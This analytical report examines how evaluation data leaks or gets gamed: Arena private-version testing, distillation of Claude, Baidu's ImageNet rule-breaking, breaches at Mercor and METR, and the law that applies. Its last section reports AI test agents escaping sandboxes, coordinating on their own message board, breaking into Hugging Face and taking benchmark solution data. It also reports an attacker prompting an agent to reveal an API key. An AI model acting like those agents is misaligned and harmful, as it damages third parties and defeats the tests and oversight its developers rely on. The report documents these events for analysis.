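Chatbot Arena was the most influential public ranking of AI models in 2025. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points just under 52%.

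Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases. They found ten from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The site published scores only for versions that developers released, so outsiders didn't see how the others scored.

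The researchers tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer who entered both and published only the better one would have moved up nine places.

Arena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many private versions as the site could handle. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

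The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues summarized their simulation as showing that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that they had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in the simulation, and that this spread determines the gain. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new visitors vote. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

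Arena is probably closer to the truth about luck, because new votes correct a lucky score, but they don't correct for a developer choosing the version that Arena's voters like or restore the scores the developer discarded. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first reply skipped this point and that the policy gives developers a strong incentive to game the ranking. Arena considers it good that developers can find the version people prefer. The Llama 4 model that took second place in April 2025 was a version Meta had tuned for conversation, different from the one it released to the public.

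Whichever estimate is right, Meta had Arena's permission for its practice runs. Arena's visitors scored its models for free, so Meta had no need to steal a scorer.

### Training on similar material

Arena also supplies developers with training data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. Entering more private versions brings in more prompts. When the researchers increased their entries from one version to three, their share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

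To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on three equal-sized mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in the style of the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the 70% mixture, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the paper's argument about Arena. But a stolen test would usually be a fixed set like ArenaHard, and training on similar prompts, which a developer could have collected lawfully, more than doubled the model's win rate on that set.

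A lab can also pay contractors to write similar tasks. A few hundred new ones in the style of a rival's benchmark would cost a leading lab very little, and contractors such as Scale AI already serve competing customers. The lab would get tasks that train the same skills and a supplier who repairs faulty ones, but not the benchmark's own answers. The purchase is legal as long as the contractor writes new tasks and doesn't resell the old ones.

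### Distillation by Chinese labs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic and other developers object when a competitor distils their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

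All three labs targeted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, as examples for its own models to imitate, and had it score answers against rubrics so that it could serve as the grader in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, labs that distil its models want either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning.

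Stealing a benchmark would also give a lab tasks and graders. But a benchmark might contain a few hundred tasks, while Claude will write and grade as many as a customer pays for. Distillation is therefore a better source of training material than theft, but a much worse source of secret answers, because Claude would have to solve the problems itself.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, all three labs were willing to deceive a supplier and break its terms on a large scale. They don't seem to have been very afraid of getting caught. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. People who expected criminal prosecution would probably have hidden their identities better. But breaking into an evaluator's server is more serious than opening a false account, so this conduct doesn't prove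 the labs would be willing to do it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three labs and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It published a summary of its findings but not the account records. It knew only about activity on its own service and what industry partners told it, so it can't tell whether the same labs tried to steal anything elsewhere.

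None of the three had officially replied when Asianet Newsable covered the accusation. The Chinese government did respond to a later accusation. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The US government claimed that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs in its new model, Kimi K3. Researchers quickly pointed out that there was no public evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

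China's commerce ministry also said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the ministry was denying the practice while arguing that it is widespread in both countries. Lichtenberg (2026) described a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. A lab that regards distillation as standard practice may not consider it theft, and could still refuse to break into a computer.

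### Baidu and the ImageNet server in 2015

Eleven years earlier, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu had also used multiple accounts to get around a limit, in an image-recognition contest called the ImageNet challenge. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test pictures on a server. Teams could upload their programs' guesses for scoring at most twice a week, a limit meant to stop them from tuning their programs to the test by trial and error.

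Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, according to ImageNet (2015). The rules would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March alone. The organisers explained that the extra submissions let the team select the best of many similar programs and choose its research methods based on test results. This gave the team some of the benefit of having the test labels, even though it never had them.

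The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, five and a half months after the irregularities began, even though the submissions had gone to the organisers' own server. They told the team that its results were not comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to enter again for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for a "mistake". Baidu then investigated and found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. VentureBeat reported that the company had fired Wu. He later denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless" in an email quoted by AIwire (2015).

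The penalties were a lost job, a year away from the contest and some embarrassment for Baidu. The organisers never mentioned legal action. If Baidu's inquiry was right, one manager broke the rules to improve his team's results. A large AI company has many managers, and some may accept a risk that the company's lawyers would have rejected. So the third premise could be true of someone inside a rival lab even if it is false of the lab's leadership.

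### What American law threatens

Stealing evaluation data could break two kinds of American law. One protects trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A private answer key appears to fit this definition. Test questions fit it less well once a tester has sent them to several developers, especially if the tester never asked those developers to delete them. The civil statute also permits independent discovery, so a lab doesn't steal a trade secret by working out the answers to questions it lawfully holds.

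An individual who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison for each count. A company faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times what the secret is worth to the company, whichever is greater. If 250 exclusive tasks are worth $2.5 million, the upper estimate given earlier, the largest possible fine would be $7.5 million. A lab that spends a billion dollars a year on training environments could afford that. The owner can also sue for its losses and the thief's gains. The threat of prison for staff probably deters a rich company more than fines or damages do.

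The other law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to get information by entering a computer without authorisation. A first offence can bring up to five years in prison if the intruder acted for commercial advantage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law just by opening it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who logged in to an evaluator's server with a borrowed password would therefore face much more risk under the Act than one who looked for test questions in company records they were entitled to read.

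The most prominent recent prosecution over AI secrets relied only on trade-secret law. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account. He was also in talks with one Chinese technology company and then founded another. The list of what he took in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* covers Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but includes no evaluation data.

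In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which carried up to 15 years each, but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The sentence was far below the maximum. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a prison term one day short of 12 months, two years of supervised release, over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. The restitution is roughly what a lab would pay for a hundred of the more expensive training tasks. But the case also took two and a half years from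 indictment to sentence, and few engineers at a well-paying lab would risk such a long case and a prison term for a set of test answers.

### Hiring a rival's staff

A lab can learn a lot about how a competitor tests its models by hiring people who worked on the tests. Elon Musk's xAI went to court over this kind of hiring, and the results were encouraging for the employer.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI. xAI also alleged in the complaint that Li had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for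 OpenAI at around the same time, but not "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026).

She dismissed the amended suit for good in June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She also noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets. Press accounts of the two suits mention source code and training techniques, but no test questions or answer keys.

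The rulings leave most of the legal risk with the employee who takes the files. A company is hard to sue if it didn't ask for secrets and doesn't know it has received them, even if it benefits. It may also learn much of what it wants without any files, since a new employee who spent a year building a rival's scorer will remember what makes answers fail. Using those memories could still violate trade-secret law, but the former employer would have trouble proving it. For an American lab, hiring is much less risky than a break-in, and the new employee can build new tests as well as describe old ones.

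### Labs outside the reach of American courts

American law deters people less if American police can't arrest them. Ding lived in California, where they could. A lab whose staff, servers and customers are all in China has much less to fear from an American prosecutor, and a government's own hackers have almost nothing to fear.

Even a successful prosecution may not establish that a foreign state was involved. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The judge found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A private Chinese lab that stole an answer key to sell more of its own models would be in a similar position, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the lesser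 charge.

State ownership may establish the missing link to a government, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the dismissal was "with prejudice", which means prosecutors can't bring the same charges again.

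The US government can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, against a Russian man and two companies over secrets stolen from an American firm. In October it used the same law against Ding's Chinese company and four entities connected with the company's funding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that a Beijing venture capital firm had given Ding's company seed money for a stake. Investors in a Chinese lab that wants foreign capital may have reason to worry about how the lab gets its data. Sanctions would matter less to a lab that has state funding and sells only at home.

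Chinese labs therefore face the weakest legal deterrent, but they have cheaper alternatives to theft, including distillation. They would gain most from stealing the answer keys and scorers for tests that outsiders use to check their claims. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed an American model by much more on CAISI's unpublished PortBench than on a public programming test. A lab that wanted to close that gap quickly might be tempted to steal the test, though there is no public evidence that DeepSeek or any other lab has tried.

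## What human attackers have taken from AI contractors and evaluators

As far as anyone knows, the people who broke into AI contractors and evaluators in 2026 were criminals who wanted money or free use of AI models. Nobody has publicly linked their attacks to a rival lab. But the March attack on the data contractor Mercor probably captured evaluation data, and an extortion gang put the stolen data up for sale. A lab might consider buying such data even if it would never hack a contractor itself.

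### How the attackers got into Mercor

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to write training material for AI models and judge the models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the company was valued at $10 billion in its last funding round.

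The attack on Mercor began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy to get the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI models. The group used the login to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing malicious code. In one of them, the code ran every time the Python programming language started on a machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the victims install the altered software themselves.

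The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Hartman (2026) reported in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the intruders entered Mercor with a stolen credential for its private network. According to research by the security firm Wiz, which Hartman also summarised, TeamPCP used a program to test which of the keys it had collected still worked, and within 24 hours it was listing the databases and storage in its victims' cloud accounts.

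According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data from them. The Next Web dates the tampering with LiteLLM to 27 March, but that must be too late if the intruder got in through LiteLLM, since the access began on 24 March. Hartman reports that LiteLLM's developers had already frozen new releases by 25 March.

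*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of samples that the attackers released, argues that LiteLLM may not have been the only way in, because 40 minutes seems too short to prepare a theft of four terabytes. But that was only how long the altered versions could be downloaded, and the intruder then had about six days inside Mercor. Copying four terabytes in six days takes a steady rate of about 60 megabits per second, which many home connections can sustain.

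### What the attackers claimed to have

On 30 March the extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had four terabytes of Mercor's data. Security researchers thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), but it wasn't clear how the gang had got the data.

The gang claimed to have taken 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. TechCrunch saw samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets, and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors.

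Mercor has confirmed much less. In a closing statement in June, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and had not affected employee data. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleged that more than 40,000 people were exposed. Both could be right, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

Readers can infer little about evaluation data from the amount of data stolen or the number of people affected. Text takes up far less space than video, so a thousand test questions with their scoring rules might take up less space than one recorded interview.

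### Rubrics, graded answers and the APEX benchmarks

Mercor has its own family of benchmarks, called APEX, which test models on work in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* provides the only detailed public evidence on whether the stolen data included the unpublished parts of APEX. It draws on two small sample files and a directory listing from a larger export of Airtable, the spreadsheet-like database Mercor used to manage its tasks. The listing shows 1,055 files in 84 workspaces, including APEX workspaces for more than a dozen fields, with tables named for tasks, criteria and quality checks. One workspace held a table of APEX results. There were also at least twelve copies of the APEX rubrics, dated from August 2025 to January 2026.

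If Lapsus$ didn't invent the listing, Mercor had files with those names and the gang had at least seen them, but the listing doesn't show what the files contained. For APEX, the analysis gives little beyond the names, which isn't enough to support its conclusion that every APEX result since the breach is suspect unless Mercor rebuilds the whole suite. Still, anyone who relies on a recent APEX score has good reason to ask whether Mercor wrote the tasks before or after March.

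The evidence that graded outputs were taken is better, because the analysis describes the records themselves. One table, in a workspace named after Amazon, compared two models' answers to the same task, with the models' full reasoning and a person's judgement of which answer was better. Another table held answers from unreleased Apple models. Other workspaces were for rubrics on AIME, a mathematics contest, and on what the analysis takes to be Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. So the attackers probably took rubrics and graded answers, and may well have taken private APEX tasks, but Mercor has confirmed neither.

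Some of APEX was never secret, because Mercor publicly shares a benchmark dataset called apex-agents on its Hugging Face page. The directory listing doesn't separate published tasks from private ones, so we can't tell from it how much a thief would have gained.

In its closing statement, Mercor calls the effect on customers' information "very limited" because many customers have their contractors work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible for OpenAI, since the samples contained a link to Feather, an OpenAI platform where Mercor's contractors worked. But that reasoning doesn't apply to APEX, which belongs to Mercor, and the statement doesn't mention APEX or rubrics.

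Mercor's systems may also have been less separate from its customers' systems than they sound. According to the analysis, Mercor required contractors to run monitoring software that took screenshots every few minutes. When a contractor graded answers on Feather, the screenshots would have shown the answers and the grading rules, and Mercor stored them in its own account. The gang claimed to have these screenshots too. The samples contained records of them, with links to the image files, but the writers hadn't seen the images.

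### A million dollars for a copy

Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the gang allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data. That is the nearest thing to a market price for stolen evaluation data.

Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter, so the price equaled about 16 hours of their pay. VPN Central's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* puts the pay at over $2 million a day, which would make the price equal to about 12 hours. Kannegieter reasons that if the stolen data covers a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay alone may be many times the price.

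The price also looks low beside what labs pay for training tasks. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a task costs $200 to $2,000, so $1 million would buy between 500 and 5,000 new ones. A lab that found 20,000 usable tasks in Mercor's files would be paying $50 each. But nobody outside the gang and any customers it has knows how many usable tasks the files contain.

A seller of stolen data has to accept a low price because the buyer can't inspect everything first and can't stop the gang from selling to competitors the next day. Buying is also risky because in the United States, knowingly buying a stolen trade secret carries the same maximum sentence as stealing one. The gang's bundle also included passport scans and bank details, which are useful to fraudsters, so part of the million dollars had nothing to do with AI.

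It was also only an asking price, and no buyer is publicly known. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* noted that the auction listing had disappeared from the gang's website. The gang may have found a buyer or been negotiating with Mercor, but Hackread could confirm neither.

Lapsus$'s own explanation, according to the anonymous analysis, was that Mercor had paid a ransom and that the gang was selling the full dataset to private bidders anyway. The analysis calls the payment "confirmed", but the only confirmation came from the gang, which has an obvious interest in making bidders think the data was worth suppressing. Mercor's closing statement doesn't mention a ransom.

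### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause and said the company was investigating. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going. Google was reportedly assessing the damage, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the labs worried more about their own methods, such as how they select and label training data, than about contractors' personal data.

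Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor altogether after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor claimed in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. The accounts conflict if Mercor counts Meta as a frontier lab.

Mercor lost Meta as a customer, but by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. The other labs stayed after receiving private briefings on what the intruder took from them, which could mean that they lost little or that they needed Mercor's specialists too much to leave. A contractor that loses one large customer and doubles in value has less reason to spend heavily on security than one that fears losing all its customers. Mercor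 says, however, that it has since added round-the-clock monitoring and regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

### The key stolen from METR

In March 2026, an attacker stole something from METR that was much easier to use than evaluation data. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, controlled through a web page that an AI model had largely written. The page was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw turned off the login check without warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could open the page.

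The server held an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a developer's models at the key owner's expense. METR suspects the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for amateurish ones whose names suggested AI agents. The attacker then prompted one of the researcher's agents to reveal the key, and set up their own login so they could come back.

Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of access to publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary tests also use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending limit on the key.

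Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes findings by the security research group Unit 42 that criminals feed stolen keys like this one into grey-market services within minutes of getting them. These services resell access to the models. One victim ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before it could stop the traffic. METR hasn't established what its thief did with the access, but resale would explain why anyone needed so much of it.

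METR found no sign that the thief took anything besides the key, and its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or other sensitive material. An attacker who got into the server of a colleague with more access might have found more, but this one seems to have been looking for API keys, which a thief can turn into money within minutes. Test answers are worth money only to someone who trains or sells AI models.

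### The attackers who nearly reached METR's data

In early May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR watched them probe its public systems. The hackers used AI agents to do much of the searching, tried passwords leaked from other websites, scanned each new service METR put online, and sent staff deceptive messages to get their logins.

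Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into its unpublished evaluation data. Its website has a viewer for transcripts of past test runs, which accepted database queries. These queries were supposed to return only published material, but a bug let users reach the rest. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but by mistake it also contained some output from models that METR classes as sensitive, such as unreleased ones.

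The attackers sent requests to this part of the site, but only in passing, and METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug. To take the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out which records were worth having and download them without triggering an error message. METR considers this highly unlikely. It had taken the viewer down after the tip-off and put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug, but the attackers didn't try the viewer again. An independent security researcher eventually found the flaw and reported it, and METR paid a reward.

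METR's reasoning is persuasive, but it depends on how complete its records were. METR says it has since improved its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier logs had gaps. Outsiders also have only METR's account of what the logs contained. Even so, METR volunteered embarrassing details, including that it had put the faulty viewer back online, and an organisation trying to hide a theft would probably have left those out.

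A thief who did find the bug could have taken working solutions from the transcripts of successful attempts and learned how an unreleased model performed. A competitor might value the performance data more, and financially motivated hackers would probably have realised that they could sell it or use it to extort the developer. In this case, the safety of the data may have depended partly on the attackers not examining one page closely.

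### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

That April, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach. They didn't tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

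Press accounts don't mention test questions or answer keys. Engineers discussing a new model are likely to mention how it scored and where it failed, so the forum may have contained information about evaluations, but there is no evidence that the intruder took it. The motive is also unknown. The intruder never publicly demanded money or offered the material for sale. This differs from the Mercor case and is closer to what one would expect from a spy or a curious individual.

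### What the intruders wanted

A desire for money, or for model access to sell, is enough to explain the three attacks of 2026 and how the attackers chose their victims. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" caught by the LiteLLM attack, and the thief who stole from METR probably found the researcher's server by searching for badly protected websites. Only the attackers in May seem to have targeted a specific evaluator, and they may have wanted frontier models more than tests.

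These cases bear on the second and third premises of the argument for expecting theft. Outsiders could reach, or come close to reaching, systems that held evaluation data through faults unrelated to how well the tests were guarded. Criminals were willing to take the risk, and they didn't need to know what a benchmark was, because a gang that copies everything on a company's servers gets rubrics as well as passports. This makes accidental theft of evaluation data more likely than deliberate theft, at least from large contractors, and a rival lab would then be involved as a buyer.

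Kannegieter expects "fast-follower" labs, especially in China, to try to get the Mercor data, and cites the distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies as a sign of this. Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, went further and said the training data was now available to China. Neither has shown that a Chinese lab bid for the data, and Kannegieter concedes that the extent of the leak is unknown. The distillation campaigns also give some reason to doubt the prediction, because a lab that can distil Claude has less need to get old data from a criminal.

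There is even less evidence about governments. The best lead in the reporting on the LiteLLM attack is an attack on different software. At the end of March, someone published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Hartman reports that Google's analysts and the company Elastic traced this attack to a suspected North Korean group. The attackers had used a stolen key of the type that TeamPCP's malware collects. Criminals had by then circulated stolen credentials on a forum with about 300,000 users, but nobody has established that the key came from there.

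If it did, a government's hackers would have started from a break-in that criminals had already carried out. The same could happen with credentials for an AI contractor. But North Korea's hackers are known for stealing cryptocurrency, and nothing in the axios case suggests they were interested in AI tests.

Criminals are also easier to detect than spies. Lapsus$ had to announce its theft to get paid, and whoever took METR's key used it for three weeks, which left evidence. The intruder's access to Mercor ended on 30 March, the day the gang announced its theft, so the dates alone don't show that Mercor would have found the intruder without that announcement. Kannegieter suggests that more sophisticated hackers may also have been trying to get into Mercor, but calls this speculative. A government that wanted the rubrics could have used the same stolen credentials during the same six days, or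 bought a copy through an intermediary, and would have had no reason to tell anyone.

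## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, looking for material about the test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Their search was narrower than that of the gang that put Mercor's files up for sale, which seems to have taken whatever it found. The break-in is the clearest publicly known theft of evaluation data. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, have each published long accounts of it. The accounts match on most of the events but differ on what the agents were after.

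### ExploitGym and CyberGym

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (*ExploitGym*, 2026) built its 898 tasks from real flaws in widely used software. The tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193).

Many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program, so finding one doesn't always lead to an attack. In each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into an attack that lets it run its own commands where it shouldn't be able to. To pass, it must retrieve a "flag", a string of characters stored where only a successful attacker could read it. It must also have used the flaw it was given and not an easier one, which a second AI model checks by reading the record of the attempt.

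The benchmark was hard when it came out in May. Within a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Some tasks are probably impossible because the flaw can't be turned into an attack. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual software defences switched off.

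CyberGym is an earlier benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model only has to trigger a known flaw. Most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, so someone stuck on an ExploitGym task might find something useful in CyberGym's files.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could install software through a shared internal service.

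OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes warning signs from well before July. In May, agents in training runs started using the shared service to leave notes for one another. One of them needed a missing file and used another user's leaked login to look for it on Hugging Face, reasoning that its exercise might have come from there. Later that month, agents in another run asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets on the site.

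On 26 June, agents attempting ExploitGym took administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

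By the next day, agents had found a previously unknown flaw in the same software and reached the internet again. One agent had worked out that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could see it. The request grew into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the METR and Redwood team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

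On 9 July, the agents took over an outside sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for CyberGym. The customer had left it open to anyone on the internet, Modal's technology chief told Axios. The agents used it as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Some agents also requested access to restricted datasets through the normal process, and a few succeeded.

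The break-in began early on 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server return some of its own files, including credentials for other systems. That afternoon, another agent got a server to run its commands. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

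A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but don't know what. The rest carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, but it has become less definite about what those datasets held. Its technical timeline, as Axios quoted it on 29 July, first called them "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions". By 3 August, when Schneier (2026) quoted the same passage in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it described five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions. Under the second wording, the agents could have found either complete answers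 or other people's partial attempts.

OpenAI's account of where the datasets were was also corrected. In July, OpenAI had said that its models got test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security company SOC Prime, explains that access restrictions kept the agents out of the main production database. The five datasets were in a separate internal database.

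OpenAI's August report gives more detail about individual files. On 12 July, agents downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. Later that day, they downloaded a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account to the hijacked sandbox, and then into OpenAI's own testing environment. An agent running on GPT-5.6 read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. If Hugging Face's count is right, all of this data came from the five datasets.

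The agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. The code isn't evaluation data, but an ordinary thief might have valued it more than anything else the agents took.

Much of the test was already public. According to gmagazine, ExploitGym is on GitHub under an open licence and Hugging Face doesn't host it, so the agents were only guessing that Hugging Face might have solutions. The paper describing the scoring rules was also public. So were working attacks for some of the Linux tasks, because Wang and colleagues took some of those flaws from a Google programme whose entries come with exploits and detailed write-ups. Copying one wouldn't have counted as a pass under the benchmark's rules, since the second model is supposed to reject known public exploits.

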